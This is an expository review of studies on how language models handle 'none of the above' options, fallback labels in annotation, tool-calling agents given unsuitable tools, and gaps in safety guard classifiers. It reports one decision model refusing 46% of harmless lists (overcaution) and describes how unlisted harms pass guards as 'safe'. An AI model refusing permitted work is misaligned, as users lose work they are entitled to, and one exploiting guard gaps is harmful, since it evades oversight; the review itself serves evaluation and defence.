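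Average accuracy was 74% on the original questions, 67% when "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer, and 35% when it replaced the right one. The models therefore missed the null option when it was correct much more often than they chose it when it was wrong, although other studies have found models that overuse "other" as a fallback label. Tam and colleagues describe the drop when the right answer was replaced as a consistent 30–50%, regardless of model size. DeepSeek-V3 did best, falling from 91% to 66%, while Claude 3 Haiku fell from 80% to 21%.

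Scores dropped much less in college mathematics (18%) than in business ethics (66%). The paper's abstract gives smaller drops, of 15% for mathematical reasoning and 48% for business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that it isn't listed. In business ethics it has to compare the merits of the options, and one of them will always seem best.

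People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In an exam study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 61% to 42% on such questions. The models' average drop was about twice as large, though the questions were different. Exam researchers also object to the option because a student can reach it by eliminating the wrong answers without knowing the right one. Eyewitnesses make an error similar to the models' and tend to identify someone from a line-up even when they should identify nobody.

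In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and three trick questions that had no correct answer and no "none" option. On average, participants scored 26.5 on the ordinary questions and caught 2.02 of the trick ones. Fourteen caught none, so the other 36 caught an average of 2.8. Most participants seem to have either questioned the options every time or never considered doing so.

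### Photographs of birds and dogs

In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) ran both tests on two small open models that take images as well as text. Each question paired a photograph with four descriptions of bird species or dog breeds. In one version the descriptions included the name of the species or breed, and in the other they gave only its appearance.

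| Options | Model | Original question | "None" added | Right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65% | 64% | 3% |
| Birds, no names | InternVL 2.5-8B | 63% | 59% | 18% |
| Birds, with names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76% | 75% | 20% |
| Birds, with names | InternVL 2.5-8B | 61% | 56% | 23% |
| Dogs, no names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63% | 63% | 4% |
| Dogs, no names | InternVL 2.5-8B | 58% | 49% | 34% |
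| Dogs, with names | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76% | 76% | 11% |
| Dogs, with names | InternVL 2.5-8B | 59% | 51% | 33% |

Class names helped Qwen reject the wrong options, especially for birds. They helped InternVL a little with birds and not at all with dogs. InternVL chose the null option more often than Qwen in both tests, so it did better when the right answer was missing and worse when it was present.

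When the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, both models correctly chose "none" every time. Failures therefore depended on how closely the remaining options resembled the right answer. Attention sinks had the same limitation in object detectors, where they removed irrelevant labels but did not stop the detectors from confusing similar breeds.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues also blurred the photographs and offered "none of the above" alongside the correct description. InternVL chose "none" for 85–97% of the blurred images, and Qwen for 5–10%. Choosing "none" was wrong, since the correct description was on the list, but it may have been InternVL's only way to abstain, because there was no separate option for "can't tell".

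A rejection threshold might not catch these errors. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) studied six models that answer questions about videos and found that removing the correct answer hardly reduced the models' confidence in whatever they chose instead. They usually gave the "none" option a probability near zero.

### Newer models

A model that picks a wrong answer in the removal test may have been unable to answer the original question. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, therefore counted only questions that a model had answered correctly in three separate runs. They removed the right answer from mathematics questions with ten options and told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if none of the choices was correct.

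GPT-5 still picked a wrong option on 10% of the questions it had reliably solved. The figure was 9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 19% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 46% for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so it might do better with more time. However, mathematics was also the easiest area for the models in Tam's study. On a smaller set of questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini failed on 42% of those it had solved, compared with 13% in mathematics. Kim and Jung caution that the two sets differ in other ways, including the number of options.

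They first had to discard 119 of the 1,237 mathematics questions, because the official answer was wrong or another option was arguably right. One question asked for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The official answer was 1:4, but 15:60 was also an option, so a model that chose 15:60 after 1:4 was removed would have been marked wrong for a correct answer. With all the questions included, GPT-5's failure rate was 14%.

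*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three "decision models": TypeSafe AI's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. These models return a probability for each choice on a list instead of writing text. Of the models in these experiments, they are the most similar to the classifiers inside a monitor. The table shows how often each chose "none of the above" when it was the only correct choice.

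| List | Jev | d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random software tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random text passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages related to the question | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles of the European Convention on Human Rights | 37% | 7% | 17% |

In the last row, the models read the facts of court cases in which none of the ten listed articles had been violated. The task is similar to that of a guard model, which compares a text with a list of prohibited things. The models named a violation anyway in 63–93% of these cases. Without a "none" choice, their average confidence was 83–87%, so a threshold of 60% would have let many of the errors through.

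GPT-6 Luna Decisions also produced an unrequested null output. It refused 46% of the lists of random choices, returning no probabilities or reason. Its percentages in the table cover only the lists it answered. A developer would have to decide how a monitor should handle such refusals.

### Agents with no suitable tool

An agent is a language model that can take actions by calling software tools. If none of its tools suits a request, it should call none of them. Giving an agent only unsuitable tools is a removal test in which a wrong call could do harm, such as transferring money instead of refunding it. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant, leading models correctly called none of them 80% of the time on average. Error rates for open models reached 37.5%.

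How often a model wrongly calls an irrelevant tool depends heavily on which tools it has. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, tested five open models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they paired requests with random tools, the models made a wrong call at most 0.16% of the time. They then built pairs in which the tool did the wrong job but the details of the request fitted its input fields. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks for sales on Nintendo Switch games by title and region. On these pairs, the models made wrong calls up to 42% of the time. Adding four more matching fields raised the maximum to 90%.

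To test whether the matching fields caused the errors, Liu and colleagues replaced one field with another that the request didn't fill. The tool still didn't suit the request, but one model's rate of wrong calls fell from 53% to 23%. Inside the models, they found one set of connections that checked whether the tool suited the request and another that matched details to fields. Strengthening the first and weakening the second removed about 80% of the errors.

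When a 14-billion-parameter model reasoned before acting, in its "thinking" mode, it made wrong calls on 29% of a sample of these requests, down from 51%. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), by contrast, reports that training methods that strengthen reasoning also increase tool hallucination. But it defines hallucination broadly enough to include cases where the only tool available is irrelevant and the model answers the question without calling it.

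Some models may have the information they need to decline but fail to use it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) studied tools that were unnecessary rather than unsuitable. A simple classifier that read a model's internal state before it began to answer ranked a request that needed a tool above one that didn't 89–96% of the time, much better than the model's own written judgement. Using that signal to steer the model reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. The performance of image classifiers with a background class also depended greatly on which of the network's outputs the designer used.

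### Why models avoid the null option

One explanation is that models learn from questions that always have an answer. Only 352 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or 2.5%, include "none of the above" among their options. To look for effects of training, Góral and colleagues gave different versions of the same model simple sums with only two wrong answers to choose from. The original Qwen2-Math-7B, trained only to predict text, objected or gave the right answer 99% of the time. After further training to follow instructions and satisfy users, it did so 16% of the time. DeepSeekMath-7B's score fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after training on human preferences. Later training can evidently sharply reduce or restore a model's tendency to reject bad options, depending on the training examples.

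Tam and colleagues added the missing examples by training Llama 3 8B on pairs of good and bad responses to questions where "none of the above" was the right answer and others where it was a wrong one. Accuracy rose from 29% to 58% on the removal test but fell from 64% to 55% on the addition test. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the training hadn't included, accuracy rose from 18% to 39% on the removal test and fell from 39% to 30% on the addition test. The model had become more likely to choose "none" on both tests, so part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for the null option, as when designers add background data to a classifier. The original model's score on the addition test was also somewhat inflated, because a model that never picks "none" guesses from three options instead of four.

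A second explanation is the way answers are scored. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews ten influential evaluations and argues that grading answers as simply right or wrong rewards guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument. If a right answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average. Guessing therefore scores better than abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero, and developers who select models by these scores will favor the ones that guess.

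This explains a reluctance to abstain better than a reluctance to choose "none of the above". On a removal test, "none" earns full marks, so a model that could detect that the right answer was missing would lose no marks by choosing it. Training experiments do support the scoring explanation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

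Announcing a penalty in the prompt had little effect. Kim and Jung told their models that a right answer earned 4 points, a wrong one cost 1 and abstaining scored 0. If $p$ is the chance that the chosen option is right, answering pays when

$$4p - (1 - p) > 0$$

or when $p$ is above 20%. With a penalty of 0.5 the break-even point falls to 11%, and with a penalty of 2 it rises to 33%. A model that took the scoring into account should abstain more as the penalty grows, unless it was already sure of its answer. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 13% of the questions it had solved at all three penalties.

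The wording of the instructions mattered much more. The next table shows how often two models picked a wrong option on questions they had solved, with the penalty fixed at 1.

| Instruction | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the expected score | 24% | 31% |
| Abstain if unsure | 22% | 33% |
| Abstain if none of the choices is correct | 13% | 9% |

Telling models to abstain when unsure hardly helped, perhaps because they weren't unsure. Telling them to check for a particular situation did work. In Góral and colleagues' study, a warning that the answer might not be among the options raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.1% to 99%, although GPT-4o stayed near zero with the same warning.

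The wording of the null option can affect how often models choose it correctly. Tam and colleagues found that a small Llama model correctly chose the option 32% of the time when it was worded "None of the above" and 13% when it was worded "Answer not found". *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a small test in which an instruction to abstain without sufficient evidence stopped GPT-4o from inventing answers, but the model then declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

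### From exam questions to monitors

When harmful prompts are rare, a monitor can do well on these tests and still raise mostly false alarms. The guard in the introduction checks 10,000 prompts, of which 50 ask for help with fraud. If it chose null for 95% of the harmless prompts, as Jev did with random tools, it would raise about 500 false alarms. Even if it caught all 50 fraud requests, its precision would be only about 9%. If it chose null for 37% of the harmless prompts, as Jev did on the court cases, it would raise about 6,300 false alarms.

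The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. Exam writers choose wrong answers to be tempting, but a request for a soup recipe has little in common with a category like fraud. A bank employee's question about how phishing works is closer to the court cases, and the number of such prompts a guard receives will affect its precision more than its average exam score does.

Results from the addition test are hard to transfer for the opposite reason. The seven-point drop in Tam's study came from questions that stated the right answer plainly among the options, whereas someone who wants help with fraud may disguise the request. None of these experiments included people trying to get a null label, so the exam results can't establish that misses will be rare.

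A team could run a removal test on its own guard by deleting "weapons" from the list of classes and sending it requests about weapons. If the guard incorrectly labels a request for a bomb recipe "fraud", a reviewer will still see the request, but no reviewer will see it if the guard correctly reports that none of the listed classes applies and the system discards null outputs. Better performance on the removal test could then mean more missed harms of kinds that the designers left off the list. A separate label for "other harmful content" would avoid this, provided that the guard can tell such requests from harmless ones.

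## Studies of fallback labels that absorb real cases

Language models that label large collections of text, for researchers or for training other classifiers, can put texts under "other", "neutral" or "no" that people would give a more specific label. These labels often serve as fallbacks because the instructions tell annotators to use them when unsure. On exam questions, models often make the opposite error and miss "none of the above" when it is the right answer.

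### A fallback rule for Bengali comments

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 58,000 comments, mostly in Bengali, from six social media platforms. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each labeled a quarter of them, and all four labeled a shared sample of 20%. They gave each comment a topic (one of seven named topics or "Other"), a sentiment, and a yes or no for both hateful content and sarcasm. For ambiguous comments, the instructions required "Other" as the topic, "Neutral" as the sentiment, and "No" for both hateful content and sarcasm. The models' prompt also told them to "prioritize neutral labeling where appropriate".

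Across the dataset, the models chose the topic "Other" for 52% of comments and the label "Neutral" for 65%. They answered "No" to hateful content for 95% of comments and to sarcasm for 96%. Some of these labels look wrong. For example, the models gave the topic "Other" to a headline about customers who couldn't get refunds from an online shop, although "Economy" was on the list.

Human annotators labeled 500 of the comments under the same rules, including the fallback rule.

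| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic "Other" | 291 | 169 | 427 | 390 | 441 |
| Sentiment "Neutral" | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok used the fallback labels much more than people did, so they assigned fewer comments to the named topics. For example, people assigned 20 comments to technology, while ChatGPT and Grok assigned two each.

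### Why the models seemed to agree

All four models answered "No" on sarcasm for 96% of the shared comments, a level of agreement that chance alone would produce. The published figures imply that each model marked, on average, only about 1% of these comments as sarcastic. Four models that each picked 1% of comments at random would all answer "No" on $0.99^4$, or 96%, of them. When one model found sarcasm, the other three almost always answered "No".

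Fleiss' kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two annotators agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how common each label is. For sarcasm both are about 98%, and Pramanik and colleagues report a kappa of −0.001. Kappa was higher for hateful content (just under 0.39), topic (0.41) and sentiment (0.56), so the models agreed on these more often than they would by chance. But when at least one model called a comment hateful, all four did so only 1.4% of the time.

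### Checking the miss rate

Pramanik and colleagues say that the models missed 79.9% of hateful comments. Their own counts don't support that figure. The models marked 14 comments as hateful on average, 32 fewer than people did, which is a shortfall of 70%. For sarcasm, the stated rate is 75% and the counts give 61%. (Both stated rates would be right if Claude had marked 7 comments as hateful and 14 as sarcastic, instead of 26 and 33, so they may come from an earlier set of labels.)

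A shortfall in counts gives only a lower bound on the miss rate. People marked 46 comments as hateful, so a model that marked 14 must have missed at least 32. The average miss rate is therefore at least about 70%, and it could be as high as 100% if the model's 14 were all comments that people hadn't marked. Claude marked 33 comments as sarcastic and people marked 35, but the two sets might barely overlap. Finding the actual miss rate requires comparing the labels comment by comment.

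Some of the human labels may also be wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback rule. Pramanik and colleagues blame the instructions, saying that every model showed the same pattern. But Claude had the same instructions and used "Other" and "Neutral" far less than people did. It had a different bias, labeling 231 comments negative where people labeled 90. The human annotators also had the fallback rule, so the rule can't by itself explain why three of the models used these labels more than people did. A direct test would have the same model label the same comments with and without the rule.

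In a controlled test of a related change, Ling and colleagues added an "Unknown" option to true/false questions, and models chose it 34.5% of the time. Without that option, the models got about 66% of the same questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. But adding "Unknown" to exam questions with four answers barely changed the results. An extra option can absorb cases that a model could have labeled, but how many depends heavily on the task.

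Fallback labels can also affect the next classifier. Pramanik and colleagues trained more than 40 models on the language models' labels. One of them, Mistral 7B, was 93% accurate on sarcasm when they compared it with the human labels. A program that always answered "No" would also be 93% accurate. The two would also have the same average F1 score, 0.48. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in a way that gives a low score if either is low:

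$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Without a classifier trained on human labels for comparison, it's unclear how much of this failure came from the labels and how much from sarcasm being rare.

### Why "Unknown" needs examples

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared nine models on the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into eight named types and "Unknown". Three had trained on labeled events from the database. The other six had only a prompt, with an instruction to use "Unknown" for vague or unclear descriptions. The table gives F1 scores for the fine-tuned models and the three commercial ones.

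| Model | Method | Bombing | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfliBERT | Fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| Confli-mBERT | Fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| ConflLlama | Fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt only | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Prompt only | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Prompt only | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Three smaller open models with the same prompt scored 0.12 to 0.17 on "Unknown".

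Reports of bombings contain words like "explosion" and "detonated", which a model can recognize without training on the database. No particular words indicate "Unknown". The label depends on how much evidence the database's coders wanted before they would name a type of attack. If a report says only that attackers killed a local official, one coder might call it an assassination and another might call it unknown. Telling a model to look for "vague or unclear" descriptions doesn't say how vague they have to be. Examples can, and the training data had 6,485 events labeled "Unknown". The prompt had five worked examples, none of them "Unknown". (The main text of the paper says the prompt had no examples, but the appendix prints all five.)

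F1 doesn't show whether the prompted models used "Unknown" too often or too rarely, so their low scores aren't evidence of overuse. The fine-tuned models made both errors. ConfliBERT labeled 820 of 10,365 armed assaults as "Unknown" and 1,717 of 4,328 unknown attacks as armed assaults.

### Seven causes behind "Inconclusive"

Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 election-related texts into six kinds of manipulation, such as conspiracy and trolling. They ran each text six times with each of three prompts and recorded "Inconclusive" if none of the six answers was valid, which happened 533 times. They then read those cases to find out why.

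| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Answer in the wrong format or not on the list | 337 |
| Legitimate political text mistaken for possible manipulation | 48 |
| Clear manipulation that the model failed to label | 44 |
| No response | 39 |
| Neutral text outside the scheme | 32 |
| Contradictory answers | 24 |
| Incomplete text | 9 |

All 337 format errors came from the prompt that included two examples of each category. Some answers put "Classification:" before the category name. Others were "None" or "Not Applicable", which the prompt didn't offer as choices. One text praised Tennessee for leading the country in innovation, and the model replied that the text contained no manipulation. The system counted this answer as a failure, though it seems to be correct.

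The same 13 texts got no response under all three prompts, which accounts for all 39 cases with no response. Madhavan and colleagues say such texts typically set off safety filters or exceed the model's abilities. Their example is an inflammatory claim about political violence in Washington. A monitor with this problem would fail to label some of the texts that most need a label.

These causes need different fixes. A program that strips out the extra word "Classification:" would correct many of the format errors, but it wouldn't find any of the 44 cases of manipulation that the model failed to label.

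### Auditing the written rules

A codebook is the set of written rules that annotators follow. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose a way to check one before using it on a large collection:

1. Have the model label a sample that already has human labels, and calculate precision and recall for each label.
2. Pick out any label with a clearly lower F1 than the rest, and the label with the largest gap between precision and recall. High recall with low precision means that the model overuses the label.
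3. Make a confusion matrix, a table with human labels as rows and the model's labels as columns. The column for an overused label shows which cases it absorbs.
4. Read five to ten texts for each common error. Decide whether the cause is the model, the human labels, an unclear rule or a question that the codebook never settled.
5. Rewrite only the unclear rules, then test them on new texts.

One study used Llama 3.3 to label statements European leaders made after summits. Three labels covered claiming credit, sharing credit and shifting blame, and a fourth, "Descriptive", was for statements that did none of these. Llama labeled 70 statements "Descriptive", but human coders had put 29 of them under credit or blame. The cause was a conflict between two rules in the codebook. One listed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as descriptive, while the other allowed credit for future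 actions. The revised rule makes such a statement descriptive only if it credits no specific actor.

The other codebook sorted reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. It originally defined "Other" mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere. Under the new rule, "Other" applies when the report contains too little information about the attacker and the target, or when the event falls outside every named type, as when unexploded ordnance injures someone. Tai and Li also narrowed the rule for assassinations, which had covered any body found with bullet wounds.

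The next table shows the effect on texts that they had not used to write the new rules.

| Label | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 44% | 54% | 42% | 53% |
| Riot | 80% | 80% | 66% | 74% |
| Government attack on civilians | 81% | 83% | 33% | 26% |
| Descriptive | 58% | 62% | 67% | 59% |
| Sharing credit | 66% | 67% | 53% | 64% |

F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Llama also found more riots, although the rule for riots hadn't changed. But it found fewer government attacks on civilians. The new rule for "Descriptive" recovered many statements that shared credit, but it also mislabeled more descriptive statements.

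Tai and Li did not change the rule for attacks on civilians because the human labels were inconsistent. A report of police destroying four militant hideouts was labeled an attack on civilians, while a report of helicopters destroying at least three was labeled an attack on combatants. Rewriting the rule to raise the score would have taught the model to copy these inconsistencies.

The violence reports also show that training examples don't always fix a residual label. A fine-tuned Mistral model had the best overall score, but on "Other" it found only 16% of cases and had an F1 of 0.23. Llama scored 0.57 on that label with the rewritten rules and no fine-tuning. The gap is large, although the comparison favors Llama somewhat because Tai and Li wrote the rules after studying its errors on the same texts. "Other" was rare in this collection and covered both unclear events and clear events of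 unlisted types, so its examples may have had too little in common to learn from.

A rule that helps one model may not help another. The rewritten "Other" also helped Gemma, a second model, but the rewritten "Descriptive" didn't produce the same gains. A further rule based on Gemma's errors improved Gemma's labels for shared credit but made Llama's worse.

Testing a new rule takes many examples. Suppose the rule corrects $d$ of the $n$ texts that have a given label and introduces no new errors. Recall rises by $d/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{d}/n$. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, it must be about 2.8 times the standard error, so $d$ must be at least $2.8^2$, or about 8. If the error affects 8% of the texts with that label, the test needs about 100 of them. A team building a safety monitor may not have 100 known cases of a rare harm.

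### Splitting the label and recording a reason

A stronger model may not solve the problem if one label has several meanings. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) asked models whether a text was for or against something. Its "neutral" label covered texts that expressed no view, were unrelated, only reported information or were too ambiguous to classify. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 confused "favor" and "against" far less often than Jev, the decision model in the court-case test, but the gap was much smaller for errors involving "neutral". Models also differ in how often they choose "neutral". In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025), Llama chose it often and GPT-3.5 far less.

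The obvious fix is to use separate labels for "none" and "unclear". Pramanik and colleagues plan to try an "Uncertain" label, but there is little direct evidence that it would help. The true/false experiment suggests that a new "unclear" label could also absorb answerable cases. Even so, it would separate doubtful cases from confident "No" labels, making the doubtful cases much easier to audit.

Better evidence supports recording a reason for each label, though mostly for removing false alarms. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to look for six themes in about 3,000 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees open-source software projects. The model gave a yes or no for each theme, with a short reason. For the four themes with the most false alarms, a second call to GPT-4o reread every "yes" along with its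 reason and could overturn it. F1 rose by between 0.04 and 0.25, depending on the theme. For the theme with the largest gain, the quality of a project's mentors, about a fifth of the labels the second call overturned had been correct.

This second pass can't recover cases already mislabeled "no", and it mislabels some more as "no". Dunivin and colleagues suggest checking a sample of the "no" labels and, if too many are wrong, rereading the "no" cases as well. The second pass would change a "no" to "yes" if anything in the text justified it. They didn't test this version.

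Reasons for null labels may also be unreliable. When Ling and colleagues used a program to read the reasoning behind "Unknown" answers, it found the right answer in 41% of cases and a wrong label in 37%. Tai and Li asked for more specific reasons, requiring Llama to name the strongest competing label and the part of the codebook that ruled it out. A reviewer could then search for every "Other" whose strongest competing label was terrorism, although Tai and Li didn't measure how many missed cases this would find.

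## Audits and tests of safety classifiers for language models

Most text that guard models check matches none of their listed harms, and developers have chosen different outputs for this case. The choice of output matters most when text is harmful in a way the list doesn't cover.

### Labels for "no match"

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for text messages that give voters the wrong election date, and the guard's list has no category for elections.

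Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, reads the list of harms as part of its prompt. It answers "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories that apply. Operators can add a category by editing the list, but they have to notice the gap first. (Recent versions do have a category for elections.)

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained much smaller models to reproduce Llama Guard's judgments, so that a safety classifier could run on ordinary processors. The models give each of seven harm categories a separate yes/no score and return "safe" if no score reaches 0.5. The team left out elections because that part of the industry standard it followed was still unstable.

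*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard with 14 harm labels and a separate label, BENIGN, for harmless text. The last harm label, "Other", covers "emerging or deployment-specific harm types" that the first 13 leave out. BENIGN therefore works as a background class and "Other" as a catch-all category. Any harm label, including "Other", makes the final verdict "unsafe". If no label reaches 0.5, GLiGuard uses the highest-scoring one, so it would classify a prompt with 0.3 for "Other" and 0.2 for BENIGN as "unsafe". The seven-category classifier always treats scores that low as "safe".

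LlavaGuard screens images and reports a safety rating and a category, which is "NA" when none applies. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds a "controversial" verdict between "safe" and "unsafe". This verdict is for text that a given policy may or may not forbid, which is a separate question from whether the list of categories covers the text.

| Guard | Output when nothing matches | Likely output for a harm missing from the list |
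|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | "safe" | "safe", unless a listed harm also fits |
| Seven-category classifier | "safe" (no score reaches 0.5) | "safe", unless a listed harm also fits |
| GLiGuard | BENIGN | "Other", which raises an alarm |
| LlavaGuard | "NA" | "NA" |
| Qwen3Guard | "safe" | "safe", or "controversial" if the text seems borderline |

Only GLiGuard's scheme has a category that covers the election prompt, and the model still has to classify the prompt as harmful. Someone trying to evade a classifier also benefits from a null label, because text with that label usually passes without review.

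### What one test found under "safe"

The seven-category study tested its models and Llama Guard on 5,761 harmful prompts, many of them adversarial, and 600 harmless ones, many of which resemble violations.

| Model | Harmful prompts labeled "safe" | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 26% | 4.8% |
| Small language model, 0.5 billion | 29% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million | 23% | 10.3% |

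When the models failed on a harmful prompt, they mostly answered "safe" rather than choosing the wrong harm, as the second hypothesis predicts. They did worst on "harmful advice": across the whole test, models of every size found only about 14% of these cases. Some of the advice doesn't read as harmful on its own, and sometimes the models named the underlying act, such as fraud, instead. Because size made so little difference, da Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category's definition and propose narrowing it.

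The test does not cover harms missing from the list. The benchmarks contained another 441 harmful prompts that fit none of the seven categories, including 24 about elections, but the team reported leaving them out of the scoring. Scoring them could have shown how often an unlisted harm is labeled "safe" and how often it is assigned to a neighboring category.

### The untested "Other" label

None of these studies compares one guard with and without an "other" label on the same data. Zaratiana and colleagues come closest, comparing the verdicts of GLiGuard's basic safe/unsafe classifier with verdicts that also used all the harm labels. A harm label can only change "safe" to "unsafe", so any gain comes from catching harms that the basic classifier missed, and any loss comes from new false alarms.

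| Prompt benchmark | F1, basic classifier | F1, with harm labels |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.0 | 69.0 |

The harm labels improved results on tests full of plainly harmful requests and worsened them on the OpenAI set, which has more ambiguous text. Average F1 rose by 0.7 points for prompts and didn't change for chatbot answers. The "Other" category could have contributed to the gains, the losses or neither.

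"Other" may also fail to catch a new harm. GPT-4.1 assigned the harm labels for training, choosing one of the 14 for each unsafe text. The examples of "Other" are therefore the unsafe texts from an existing dataset that GPT-4.1 couldn't place in another category. Image classifiers with a background class improved mostly on the kinds of unfamiliar input they had trained on, and the same could easily happen here.

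The missing experiment looks easy to run on GLiGuard, because its labels are part of the input and its training randomly dropped 15% of them. A team could delete "misinformation" from the list and test the guard on misinformation prompts, once with "Other" available and once without. Repeating this with harmless prompts would measure how many false alarms "Other" adds.

Another option is to give the guard no list. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, used general-purpose language models as guards and tried a long moderation prompt with and without a list of 11 harm categories. Adding the list raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 1.8 for gpt-oss-120b, made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and lowered accuracy by 2.8 points for Mistral Large 3. A much shorter prompt, which just asked the model to classify the text as harmful or not, beat both long prompts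 for GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b but was 10 points worse for Claude. So a guard can often do without a list, at least for familiar harms. Every harm in this test was on the list, so the test can't show whether an open question works better for unlisted harms.

### An audit of 17 taxonomies

A list of harms can also leave something out because all its entries describe the same kind of thing. Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, collected 174 category definitions from 17 taxonomies, nine of which belong to deployed safety systems and eight of which are child-safety or research frameworks. They recorded whether each definition describes the model's output, the user's intent or the user's situation. For definitions that describe the user's situation, they also recorded whether the user, the AI system or another person causes the harm.

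| What the definition describes | Categories |
|---|---|
| The model's output | 104 |
| The user's intent | 25 |
| The user's situation | 15 |
| Too vague to code | 30 |

None of the 15 definitions about the user's situation covers harm that another person is doing to the user. Ten describe harm caused by the AI system, as when a child becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot. One concerns self-harm, two concern children who reveal personal information, and two don't specify a source of harm.

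Egal and Taskin give the example of a child who asks for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Llama Guard's list includes child abuse, but only as something a response must not encourage. KORA, a child-safety benchmark, also defines its category "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability" only by what the model must not say. A guard that labels the child's message "safe" is therefore applying its taxonomy correctly. The label means that the text contains nothing to block, even though the child may be in danger.

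The coding follows the wording of the definitions, which doesn't always match how people use the guards. For example, Llama Guard's definitions all begin with "Responses that", but operators also use it to screen prompts. The finding that no category covers harm by another person applies only to the 144 definitions clear enough to code. All 13 categories from WildGuard, a widely used guard, were too vague to code.

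Egal and Taskin also wrote five messages in which a child reveals possible harm and sent them to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 replies contained the kind of open, non-leading question that specialists in interviewing children recommend. All six chatbots recognized the harm when the child reported the abuse of a named friend and asked how to keep it secret, but they did much worse when the child mentioned her own situation in passing. These results are consistent with the audit, but they don't show that the missing category caused the poor replies, because a chatbot's reply depends on far more than its guard's taxonomy.

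Adding a category for children's disclosures of abuse would not be enough and could do harm. Existing guards respond to a match by blocking or refusing, which is the wrong response to a child who has just disclosed abuse. Telling a parent may alert the abuser. Children also often say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a sensitive classifier would flag many ordinary complaints.

### Harmless examples in training

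A safety classifier learns what to label "safe" largely from its harmless training examples. For its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" describing both forbidden and permitted content, and used language models to generate training text of both kinds from it. The first version increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a successor in January 2026.

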